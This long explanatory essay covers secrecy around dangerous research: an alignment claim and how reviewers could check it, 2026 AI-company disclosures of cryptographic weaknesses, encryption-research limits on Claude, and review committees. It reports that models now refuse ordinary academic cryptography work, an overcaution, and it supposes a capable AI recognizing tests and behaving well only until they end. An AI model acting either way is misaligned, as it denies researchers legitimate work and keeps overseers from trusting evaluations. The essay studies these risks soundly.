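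There seems to be no published account of vetted reviewers seeing a withheld alignment result and then reporting whether it worked. Policies and norms for this kind of exchange exist, but there is no channel for it. In September 2022, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* proposed a central hub where anybody could submit sensitive work and only approved people could read it, with stricter approval for the most sensitive items. The author then consulted about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them had, and there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for coordinating between people with different levels of access. The author also expected researchers at large organizations to submit only what they would have published anyway.

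If Noor found willing reviewers, they could verify parts of her claim. The exchange that Ines and Tomas used would confirm everyone's identity and record a hash of her text, so that any later change could be detected. If her solution included a theorem, she could prove that she had a valid proof without revealing it. But the theorem would describe a mathematical model of an AI, and someone would still have to judge whether real systems resemble that model. Other people's theorems could help expose impossible claims. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarizes one paper that proves lower limits on how difficult alignment is, even under ideal conditions.

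Reviewers could also test Noor's method without reading it. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Noor's method could take the place of the private data. Noor and the reviewers would both inspect the program that tests the method, and the reviewers would see only that program and the scores.

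No program could check the whole claim, partly because people disagree about what it means. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes a solution as a detailed plan that people could realistically carry out, with high confidence that it would work. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* separately considers the case where people avoid disaster but lose the main benefits of superintelligent AI. If Noor's method made an AI safe by making it nearly useless, she could say that she had solved the problem, and a reviewer could reasonably disagree.

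Testing has limits even when everybody agrees on the goal. If reviewers run 10,000 tests and the model never misbehaves, they can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves on less than about 0.03% of similar occasions, by the same arithmetic as for the tests of Google's circuits. A model that handles ten million daily requests could still misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that later situations resemble the tests. Noor's claim concerns systems more capable than any the reviewers have, and such a system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over.

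People therefore have to judge Noor's reasoning, and a few people aren't enough. Suppose one such claim in 1,000 is right, and an expert who studies one accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. If one expert approves her solution, it still has less than a 1% chance of being right. If three experts approve it independently, the chance rises to about 42%. Each additional expert could also leak the method, and many of those best able to judge it work for companies that would profit from it. A standing review committee might solve some of these problems, but a published claim gets far more critics at no cost to its author.

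*Possible responses to discovering a possible infohazard*, a forum discussion from January 2025, offers a compromise for someone who thinks she has solved corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets the people in charge correct it or switch it off. She would show the solution to a group she chooses and publish it if they find that it doesn't work. If it does work, she would plan the next steps with them and, by default, publish after a reasonable delay. This at least lets others learn from failed solutions.

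Most of those who replied wanted her to publish in any case. They argued that companies will build powerful AI whether or not they know how to control it, so withholding a method of control only makes an accident more likely. The main argument against publishing is that a corrigible AI obeys whoever is in charge of it, and that could be a dictator. A working solution could therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't make AI any more capable. For now the case for publishing looks stronger, because companies are already building the systems and it is risky to rely on a method that only a small group has checked.

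Alignment may also have no single solution that a researcher could withhold. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. On that view, researchers would gain more from a shared record of failures than from one person's secret plan.

Noor should try to publish her argument that the method makes an AI safe while withholding the details that make training cheaper, as reviewers once recommended for the flu papers. Critics could then challenge her reasoning without learning how to cut training costs. If the argument makes no sense without those details, she can still look for reviewers, but she should expect everyone else to treat the claim as unproven, even if she is honest.

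## What happened when AI companies withheld attacks on internet cryptography?

Unlike Noor, who has no official body to take her alignment result to, an American company that finds an attack on encryption can go to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased AI models, and reported them to the government. In December they told the public that the weaknesses existed but kept the details secret.

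### From private reports to a public warning

That summer Anthropic also disclosed an attack in the usual way. Its researchers had used a Mythos model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and to other companies. It then published the attack on July 28 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack didn't affect any system in use.

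VandeHei said that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

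On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on an unrelated subject, lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new post-quantum standards. Security researchers had spent days sharing rumors of a "bombshell", according to a news summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

On December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. These operators already faced a deadline on January 1 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On the night of December 2, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to move as soon as possible.

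On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that they were the source. They disclosed that:

- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- the new post-quantum standards are unaffected;
- the public faces no immediate threat;
- both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

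They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods of attack and the exact dates of discovery.

### Why Anthropic published one attack and withheld another

Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. The grid is easy to navigate with the key and very hard without it. Two of the new standards use structured lattices, whose extra patterns make them more efficient but may also make them easier to attack. Anthropic found a way for a quantum computer to exploit those patterns.

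The attack matters mainly because of how its cost grows. Suppose the best old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 10⁶⁰ × *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. These formulas are invented, but they show the effect:

| Key size | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 10³⁸ steps | about 10⁷⁵ steps |
| 512 | about 10¹⁵⁴ steps | about 10⁸⁴ steps |

The new attack works far better than the earlier one against the large key, though far worse against the small key. Nobody could carry out either attack on either key, but cryptographers still care because they had counted on larger keys to add much more protection than they do against the new attack.

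Anthropic had shared the papers on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day the papers came out. The panel found that using the attack against today's standards would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, a scale it called "galactic". It advised people to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. Anthropic's other results also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

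Publishing these papers therefore helped engineers decide what to install without giving attackers anything they could run. Without the details, engineers would have known only that somebody had found a problem with lattices, and might have postponed the whole move.

Neither company explained in the joint statement why it treated the other weaknesses differently, but the likely reason is that those weaknesses affect cryptography already in use. Replacing it will take years, and if the attacks run on ordinary computers, attackers don't need to wait for a quantum computer.

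The withheld attacks posed no immediate threat, probably because of their cost. Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, understood that they were too expensive to be practical for now. Withholding them may still be useful, because other people can make an expensive attack cheaper once its inventor publishes it. Contestants with AI agents took only a few months to improve on Google's quantum circuits.

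Secrecy will probably not last as long as the slower defenders need. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't said whether they found the same ones. If they did, rediscovery is quick, and if they didn't, there may be more weaknesses for others to find. Suppose outsiders would need two years on average to find the withheld weaknesses, so that *r* is 0.5 a year. The secret then has about a 75% chance of lasting until the middle of 2027, when the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems, and a 13% chance of lasting until the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems.

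### Who knew, and what outsiders could check

| | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | New standards, in theory | Some cryptography in use |
| Who heard before the public | Independent cryptographers | US government, then Britain and at least one company |
| What the public received | The full papers | A warning and advice |
| What outsiders can check | The mathematics | Only how informed people behave |

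The companies disclosed the withheld weaknesses selectively, and nobody has published the conditions for access, a list of recipients or a way to apply. The companies chose to tell the US government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A bank in Nairobi that wanted to know whether its systems were at risk had no equivalent of the IBBIS application form.

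Experts could test the lattice papers immediately, but those without access to the withheld weaknesses could not test them. Keegan Ryan, who had forged the Google proof in April, answered detailed questions about the lattice papers within a day in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). On December 3, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that he saw three plausible explanations for the warning about the withheld weaknesses: a new attack on the mathematics that protects today's systems, a more efficient quantum attack, or an advance in correcting quantum computers' errors. No public information made any of these more likely than the others.

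The best check available came from Britain, where Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that it concerned algorithms in use. He wouldn't name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies, beyond the reach of criminals.

Britain's confirmation makes an honest error less likely, because Britain has capable codebreakers and would have looked foolish if it had endorsed a mistake. But Whitehouse didn't describe how his agency had tested the claim, and the agency's information came from the one it was supposedly checking. The two countries' intelligence services also work closely together, and both have reasons to keep such attacks secret. The confirmation would offer little protection if both governments wanted to exaggerate the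 danger or play it down.

The companies' spending is also evidence that they are not bluffing. They are bringing forward a difficult and expensive overhaul of their systems by years.

### What a partial warning did

Suppose Lena manages encryption at a British bank and is about to install the new standards. On Monday, November 30, she reads that AI has found an attack on them. On Wednesday the NCSC advises organizations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Later that day the NSA tells its own audience to speed up immediately, while a joint statement by three US agencies plays down any "immediate and widespread threat". On Thursday the NCSC advises "urgent action" but keeps its deadlines. The prime minister's office says the danger is real but neither imminent nor pervasive (The News International,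 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

Prince also wavered. He began with "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." By the next day, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) was quoting a calmer message from him that began "We're not doomed".

These messages can all be true. Even if nobody has been harmed yet, people need to act now when the fix will take almost as long as the time left. Officials who couldn't say how much time was left had trouble explaining this, and Lena had no way to work it out for herself.

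The timing made things worse because the two announcements were easy to confuse. The lattice papers described a theoretical attack on the replacement cryptography, and two days later the NSA warned about the cryptography being replaced. A manager who confused them could have concluded that the replacement was broken and stayed with the weaker system. Whitehouse had to tell reporters that the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies repeated on Saturday that they were unrelated. If the companies and the government had planned the announcements together, they could have left a few weeks between them or explained the difference on the first day.

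Speculation began within hours. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the discoveries came from AI companies and the NSA had mentioned no progress in quantum hardware. He guessed that it affected common forms of elliptic-curve cryptography, the kind that protects Bitcoin. On December 7 the *New York Times* also identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Neither company has confirmed this. If it is right, one of the main secrets was public five days after the NSA's warning, and outsiders now know roughly where to look for the attack.

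Some cryptocurrency owners acted without waiting for certainty. Tsai noted that within hours of the warning, four Bitcoin wallets inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer kinds of address. Prices tumbled, according to the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*. Moving old coins to a safer address was a sensible precaution, but people who sold in a hurry were mostly guessing what others would believe. Anyone briefed before the warning could also have sold first. No report suggests that anyone did, but a secret like this needs rules on trading as well as on leaks.

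Despite the confusion, the warning gave managers like Lena a reason to stop waiting. Some had justified delay by arguing that powerful quantum computers might never arrive, and Whitehouse told them this was no longer an acceptable excuse. Postlethwaite observed that moving to post-quantum cryptography was the right response under all three of his explanations. With the missing details, Lena would have known which systems to replace first and how long she could safely take.

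### From withholding results to limiting research

Within days the argument had shifted from what researchers may publish to what they may study. According to a timeline in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay dated December 8, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4 that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptographic investigations and confine further work to small teams that cooperate with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He wrote that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

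On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering three further measures:

- security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic research with AI;
- limits on how far commercial customers can use AI to attack encryption;
- privileged access for the agency to new discoveries.

Two days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous AI abilities, including codebreaking, for government institutions and national laboratories.

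Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back the same day. According to Grubbs, the agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied that it wanted to slow technological progress. But the agency could still have asked for a pause in one narrow field, to keep the results from being stolen, without wanting to slow AI in general.

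Anthropic then adopted a policy that, from December 8, forbids customers to use Claude to look for new or better attacks on common kinds of encryption, or to work on the hard mathematics that keeps them secure. Automatic checks enforce the ban in the company's strongest public models. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*. TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said safeguards had to keep up with AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

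The ban applies even to customers Anthropic has vetted for dangerous security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Who can join | Examples of what Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Identity and the kind of security work |
| Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Background checks on staff, and certificates or published work |
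| Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government |

A company at the top level may use Claude to attack a power grid's computers with the owner's permission, but not to look for new weaknesses in the encryption those computers use. This makes some sense, because the grid's owner can repair a flaw the testers find, whereas a new attack on a common cipher endangers people worldwide who never agreed to the test. But it also means that Anthropic currently allows no one to use Claude for this research, whatever proof they offer of their identity, purpose or skill.

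Anthropic expects the checks to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. Very few people do cryptographic research, so even that small percentage could include a large share of their sessions. In a million sessions, the checks could affect up to 60. If cryptographers had started only 100 of those sessions, the checks could affect more than half of their work. Anthropic has also warned that it may block permitted work by mistake, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. A useful figure would be the share of honest cryptographers' sessions that the checks interrupt.

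### Goldwasser, Grubbs and ITIF on the limits

The case for withholding the attacks is fairly strong. A defense exists, most defenders can install it without seeing the attack, and publication could help criminals and hostile governments before defenders finish installing it. The three main critics objected to limits on research, and none of them demanded that the companies publish their methods.

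Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor, won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure and closer work with security agencies. It opposes slowing discovery itself, because people trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses a business interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products.

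In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument to defend testing their models. They also announced new safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop attacks, so the companies apply her reasoning more readily to their own staff than to their customers.

Her argument works well against a long pause, because if foreign laboratories keep working, American defenders lose their early warnings while their adversaries catch up. It is weaker against a pause of a few months. An attack can't be stolen before it is developed, so a leading laboratory that waits until critical systems have changed over may prevent a theft while those systems are still vulnerable. Models that anyone can download have recently trailed the best closed ones by about eight months on security tests, so a pause much longer than that would probably hurt defenders more than it helped them.

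Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but expects broad limits to be a catastrophe for public research. Colleagues have told him that models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He thinks large companies will negotiate exceptions, while small firms and independent researchers will not get them. In his view, some academics will move abroad and others will join AI companies, where their work will be secret. The NSA could then get the control over cryptography that it has sought for decades. It sought that control most openly in the early 1980s, when it persuaded researchers to submit papers for review.

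His most convincing point is that engineers need strong models now for four parts of the repair work: understanding what an attack implies, finding vulnerable systems, judging alternatives and designing replacements. Anthropic's rules seem to have little effect on finding vulnerable systems. They hinder judging alternatives, because cryptographers judge a cipher by trying to break it, and the ban also covers attacks on the post-quantum replacements. Anthropic concedes that its checks may block work on designing replacements.

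His larger prediction is less certain. On December 8 the formal ban covered only one company's models, and researchers could still use others, including models they can run on their own computers. The ban may stop an amateur who depends on Claude, but it won't stop a government with its own models, and an honest professor may lose a tool. His fears would look much more realistic if every leading company adopted similar rules or the US government required clearances.

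Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) says in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the reported measures could be the most significant American controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s. He cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have let government agencies hold copies of the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, who later published the attack on master keys for door locks, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned the plan. Castro also cites a standard for generating keys that the NSA secretly influenced and that American officials withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

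Both cases show why outsiders need to be able to test what the government recommends. They are imperfect precedents, because the NSA was then trying to get weaker encryption adopted, whereas in December it publicly urged people to install stronger encryption. They are more relevant to the reported plan for privileged access. An agency that learns of every new attack first could use it to read foreign messages until the public finds out, which would give the agency a reason to delay the next warning. The December warning came months after the private talks began, and outsiders can't tell how much of that delay was necessary because the companies are withholding the dates of discovery.

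### Could a zero-knowledge proof have shown that the claim was true?

If the companies could break a full-size key today, they could easily prove it. For some kinds of cryptography, anyone can turn tomorrow's lottery numbers into a public key whose private key nobody knows. The companies could publish the private key a week later without revealing their method or endangering any real account. This would show which algorithm they had broken, but they could hide that with a zero-knowledge proof covering many algorithms, as Ines did with her 1,000 components.

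By VandeHei's account, however, the companies hadn't cracked encryption. To prove that they had a faster method, they could run it on a shorter key inside a zkVM, the kind of software Google used to prove that its circuits worked. The proof would show that the secret program found the key in fewer steps than the best public method needs. But proving such a long computation might take too much computing power, and a method that works on a short key may not work on a full-size one. The companies could instead prove that they hold a valid mathematical proof of the attack's speed. They may not have one, though, because many attacks on ciphers rest partly on unproven assumptions that seem to work.

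The companies would also have to choose their proof system carefully. Google's relied partly on elliptic curves, and if the companies can attack those, a skeptic could reasonably suspect a forged proof. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes STARKs, a kind of zero-knowledge proof he helped invent. STARKs rely on hash functions, so they would avoid this problem.

A proof might have been possible, but it probably wasn't worth making. It would have confirmed to rival governments that a faster attack exists, and shown roughly how much faster, which is the danger Gidney described after Google's experiment. Lena would have received the same advice as before. Skeptics who refuse to spend money on a warning they can't check would have gained the most, but the support of two governments and eight large companies has probably persuaded most of those who could be persuaded.

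It would have been easier and safer for each company to publish a commitment, by posting a hash of its report on the day it told the government. Anyone could then eventually have checked what the company knew and how long the public waited to find out. Anthropic already posts thousands of such hashes in its ledger of software flaws, so one more would have attracted little attention.

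## Who should decide what is withheld, and who can check the decision?

A dated hash could have shown when Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses they withheld, but not whether they were right to withhold them. The companies made that choice in talks with the US government, and other people might have chosen differently. When several parties hold the same result, the rule they follow for withholding or releasing it can matter as much as how careful each of them is.

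### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories have independently found the same attack on encryption. Each wants what is best for the public and decides alone whether to publish. Four think publication would do more harm than good, so they keep quiet. The fifth disagrees and publishes, so the attack becomes public even though the other four chose to withhold it.

When several laboratories can each release a discovery on their own, the most optimistic judgment of the danger determines whether it is released, even if none of the laboratories is selfish and their judgments are correct on average. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

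In their model, publishing has a true value, which is negative if it would do harm. Each laboratory's estimate of that value has a standard error of one unit, and it publishes if the estimate is above zero. If publishing would really do one unit of harm, a laboratory gets the decision wrong when its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five gets it wrong is

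1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

With 20 laboratories it is 97%.

The curse also works in reverse. If publishing would do one unit of good but any of the five can veto it, the group wrongly keeps the secret 58% of the time. Conjecture's rule has this weakness because it requires the coordinator and every project member to agree before a secret becomes more open.

The same assumptions give these results for other ways of deciding:

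| How the five laboratories decide | Chance of releasing a result that does one unit of harm | Chance of withholding a result that does one unit of good |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Any one can block it | 0.01% | 58% |

Voting and averaging do this well only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same flawed estimate of the danger, every figure in the table becomes 16%.

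### Pooling, voting and deferring

Averaging does best in the table, but the laboratories may not know that the others exist, and asking another laboratory for its opinion could reveal the attack. If the laboratories still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence, Bostrom and colleagues would have them vote, or defer to a law, a custom or an agreed decision maker. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that recombined DNA until they could discuss the safety rules. The pause held until their conference the following February.

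A laboratory that can't consult anyone can guess how the others would vote, or demand stronger evidence before it publishes. It should ask how reliable its estimate would be if every other laboratory had decided against publishing, since its own decision matters only in that case. Suppose four laboratories could publish, and such results are as likely to do good as harm. The best rule is for each to publish only if it estimates that the result will do more than one unit of good. This cuts the chance of releasing a result that does one unit of harm from 50% to 9%, while a result that does one unit of good is still released 94% of the time. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect everyone who acts alone, because people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

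It is also hard to say who should vote. If only laboratories able to release the result could vote, the vote would lean toward release, because it would exclude laboratories that abandoned the research because it looked dangerous. It would also exclude everybody whose bank account the attack would expose.

The main objection is that deferring to the group can suppress information that ought to be public. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favor their principle, a concession that *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. They also accept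 that more deference would make things worse where a group already leans heavily toward silence.

That seems the right way to apply the idea. A scientist who could win a prize for publishing first probably needs another reason to keep quiet, unlike an intelligence officer who could go to prison for leaking.

### Discoverers, employers, journals, committees and governments

The discoverer usually understands the result best but also wants credit for it. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, said of researchers in this position, "You're an interested party." Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped lay the foundations of modern encryption in the 1970s, published his work despite objections from the NSA. He turned out to be largely right, but he told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) he was troubled that he had listened to his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

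An employer can act quickly and enforce its decision through contracts, but it may profit from secrecy or from the publicity a discovery brings. Journals have less to gain from any one result, but they don't see it until a paper is submitted. Hellman remarked that if the government stopped researchers from publishing, they would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. An author can also take a rejected paper elsewhere, so the most permissive journal decides whether it is published. In 2003 a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that is easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. This helps as long as all the important journals take part.

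An independent committee can include people with no stake in the result. But the American board that reviewed the H5N1 papers reversed itself within months, and the IBBIS committee decides only who may see material that others have chosen to withhold.

Governments can forbid publication, and they may know from secret sources what an adversary already has. But they may also want to use the attack themselves, and their laws stop at the border, so one country can release what others withhold, just as one laboratory can. Even within its own borders, a government can fail to keep information secret. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes how a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The government dropped the case after somebody else published the information.

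### When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned the engineers' society organizing a symposium that some of the symposium's cryptography papers might break arms export law. Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried and failed to get a law restricting such research, then looked for a voluntary arrangement.

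Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes what followed. A group of nine, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, met to design a system. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. They recommended a trial of these steps:

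1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
2. The NSA promptly returns it with any cuts or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the advice.

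One member, George Davida, voted against the plan. The Patent Office had once ordered him not to disclose an encryption device he had invented, under threat of two years in prison, and lifted the order only after protests. He feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the system had handled about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in two of them, and everyone involved was satisfied with how those were settled. Pierce still called the system a failure, quoting a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But the NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper, and a voluntary system can't stop an author who chooses not to take part, however many others do.

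Review lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The NSA had meanwhile turned to research funding and national standards, where it had more control and outsiders could see less. In 1979 Inman had publicly denied that the NSA had weakened the DES encryption standard. An internal history declassified in 2009 showed that the agency had pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as in the original design.

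Foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption more slowly than Inman had feared. He later said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide encryption that protected companies as well as the government. His agency had the technical skill to judge the papers, but it mainly considered how they would affect its eavesdropping.

Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced AI.

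### A committee with a public log

The procedure in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published in July 2026, would give outsiders much more to check than the NSA did. Suppose Noor wants to withhold the part of her alignment method that makes training cheaper. She would need a committee of at least herself, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. An AI company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary. The company would still have to name an outside reviewer if it claimed that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. For claims used to justify deploying a system, a standing body would have to decide and keep minutes.

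The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible and how severe the harm is;
- whether cuts or controlled access would reduce it;
- how much to release, and to whom;
- a date or condition for considering wider release.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse to restrict the material. When material is withheld, a public log records what kind it is, the level of restriction, the review date and the names of those who signed. Anyone may object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

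The date is probably the most useful safeguard, because an outsider can see that it has passed without knowing anything about Noor's method. An outsider would find it much harder to argue that the restriction is too broad without seeing what it covers. Noor also helps judge her own request, and her signature in the log exposes her to the coercion Gidney worried about. She could give evidence to the committee without sitting on it.

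The procedure doesn't say how the committee should vote. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a result that does a unit of harm has a 40% chance of being released if all three members must agree to withhold it. A majority vote reduces this chance to 7%.

A company that adopted the procedure alone would take on burdens its rivals avoided, so the proposal relies on conferences, funders and regulators to require it. The proposal has not yet been tested.

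*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a hypothetical international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, under which high-risk organizations would register their research plans and submit their results before publishing them. Noor would then need permission to publish, whereas under the committee procedure she has to justify withholding something. Automated classifiers could speed up the checks. Registration would also make it harder for anyone caught doing banned research to plead ignorance, because either they hid the work or the authority mistakenly allowed it.

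Prior approval makes sense for a narrow class of results that could do great damage within days of release. If it were required more widely, any delay or misunderstanding at the authority would keep results secret. The proposal does not settle which research to ban or who would staff the authority, and it warns that governments could use such powers to suppress legitimate work.

Another option is to release only part of the material. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed models that estimate how an AI system could cause harm and how likely that is. Participants favored sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some thought that a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive. They also wanted legal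 protection for people who report a danger before anyone has a remedy, and a neutral body to receive the reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Jackson and colleagues add that an organization shouldn't audit a company it also advises, and suggest assigning evaluators at random. Random assignment would also stop Noor from picking two friends for her committee.

### When newcomers can't see the reasons

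Secrecy can weaken the judgment of the people who will later sit on such committees. Some biosecurity researchers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, have complained that newcomers defer to senior colleagues whose reasons they can't see. Senior researchers disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and explaining why an idea is off limits may spread it. Some junior researchers therefore stick to a short list of approved subjects, such as protective equipment and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light.

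Withholding information also makes it hard to persuade outsiders. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion and last about five years. An official asked to pay for them would want to know what kind of pandemic could justify the expense, and the adviser may feel unable to say.

The complaint rests on personal experience, some of it reported anonymously, so it can't show how common the problem is. In the model, though, if four junior members of a panel copy the fifth, the panel's vote reflects only one person's opinion, and the chance of a wrong release rises from 3% to 16%.

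The head of one biosecurity grant program replied that much of the field's opacity has causes unrelated to hazards, such as the time it takes to write things up and the strain that openness can put on relations with donors. Suggested remedies included a hotline for newcomers, a closed forum and a written manual on what counts as hazardous. The manual looks most promising, because newcomers can dispute a written rule without learning the secrets it covers.

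### What an outsider needs to see

Suppose a public office withholds the mathematician's factoring method, and Rosa, a journalist, wants to check that decision without learning the method. The office could go wrong in several ways, and Rosa would need different information to check for each.

- It could alter its files later to look wiser than it was. Rosa needs a dated hash of the result and of the written reasons.
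- It could be hiding an embarrassment. She needs the rule it applied and the broad kind of harm it fears.
- The people deciding could gain from secrecy. She needs to know who they are, who appointed them and what interests they have.
- It could keep the secret out of habit. She needs a date for the next review, and a public notice whenever the office extends the restriction.
- It could simply be mistaken about the danger. Rosa can't judge that herself, so she needs a reviewer whom the office didn't choose, who reads the file and reports whether the reasons hold up.

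A public entry might read: "Result 14, withheld March 3 because it could expose private communications. Outside reviewer agrees. Next review September 3." The hash would appear beside it, and a separate page would list the rules and the panel's members. If the entry mentioned factoring, thieves would know where to look. The office could also publish entries in monthly batches, omit the discoverer's name and not say which panel members judged which case.

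The reviewer can read a sample of the files, so that no additional person knows all the secrets. Suppose the office holds 100 secrets, each in its own file, and has no good reason to withhold 10 of them. A reviewer who reads 20 files chosen by public lottery has about a 90% chance of opening at least one of those 10. The hashes prevent the office from rewriting a weak file after the draw.

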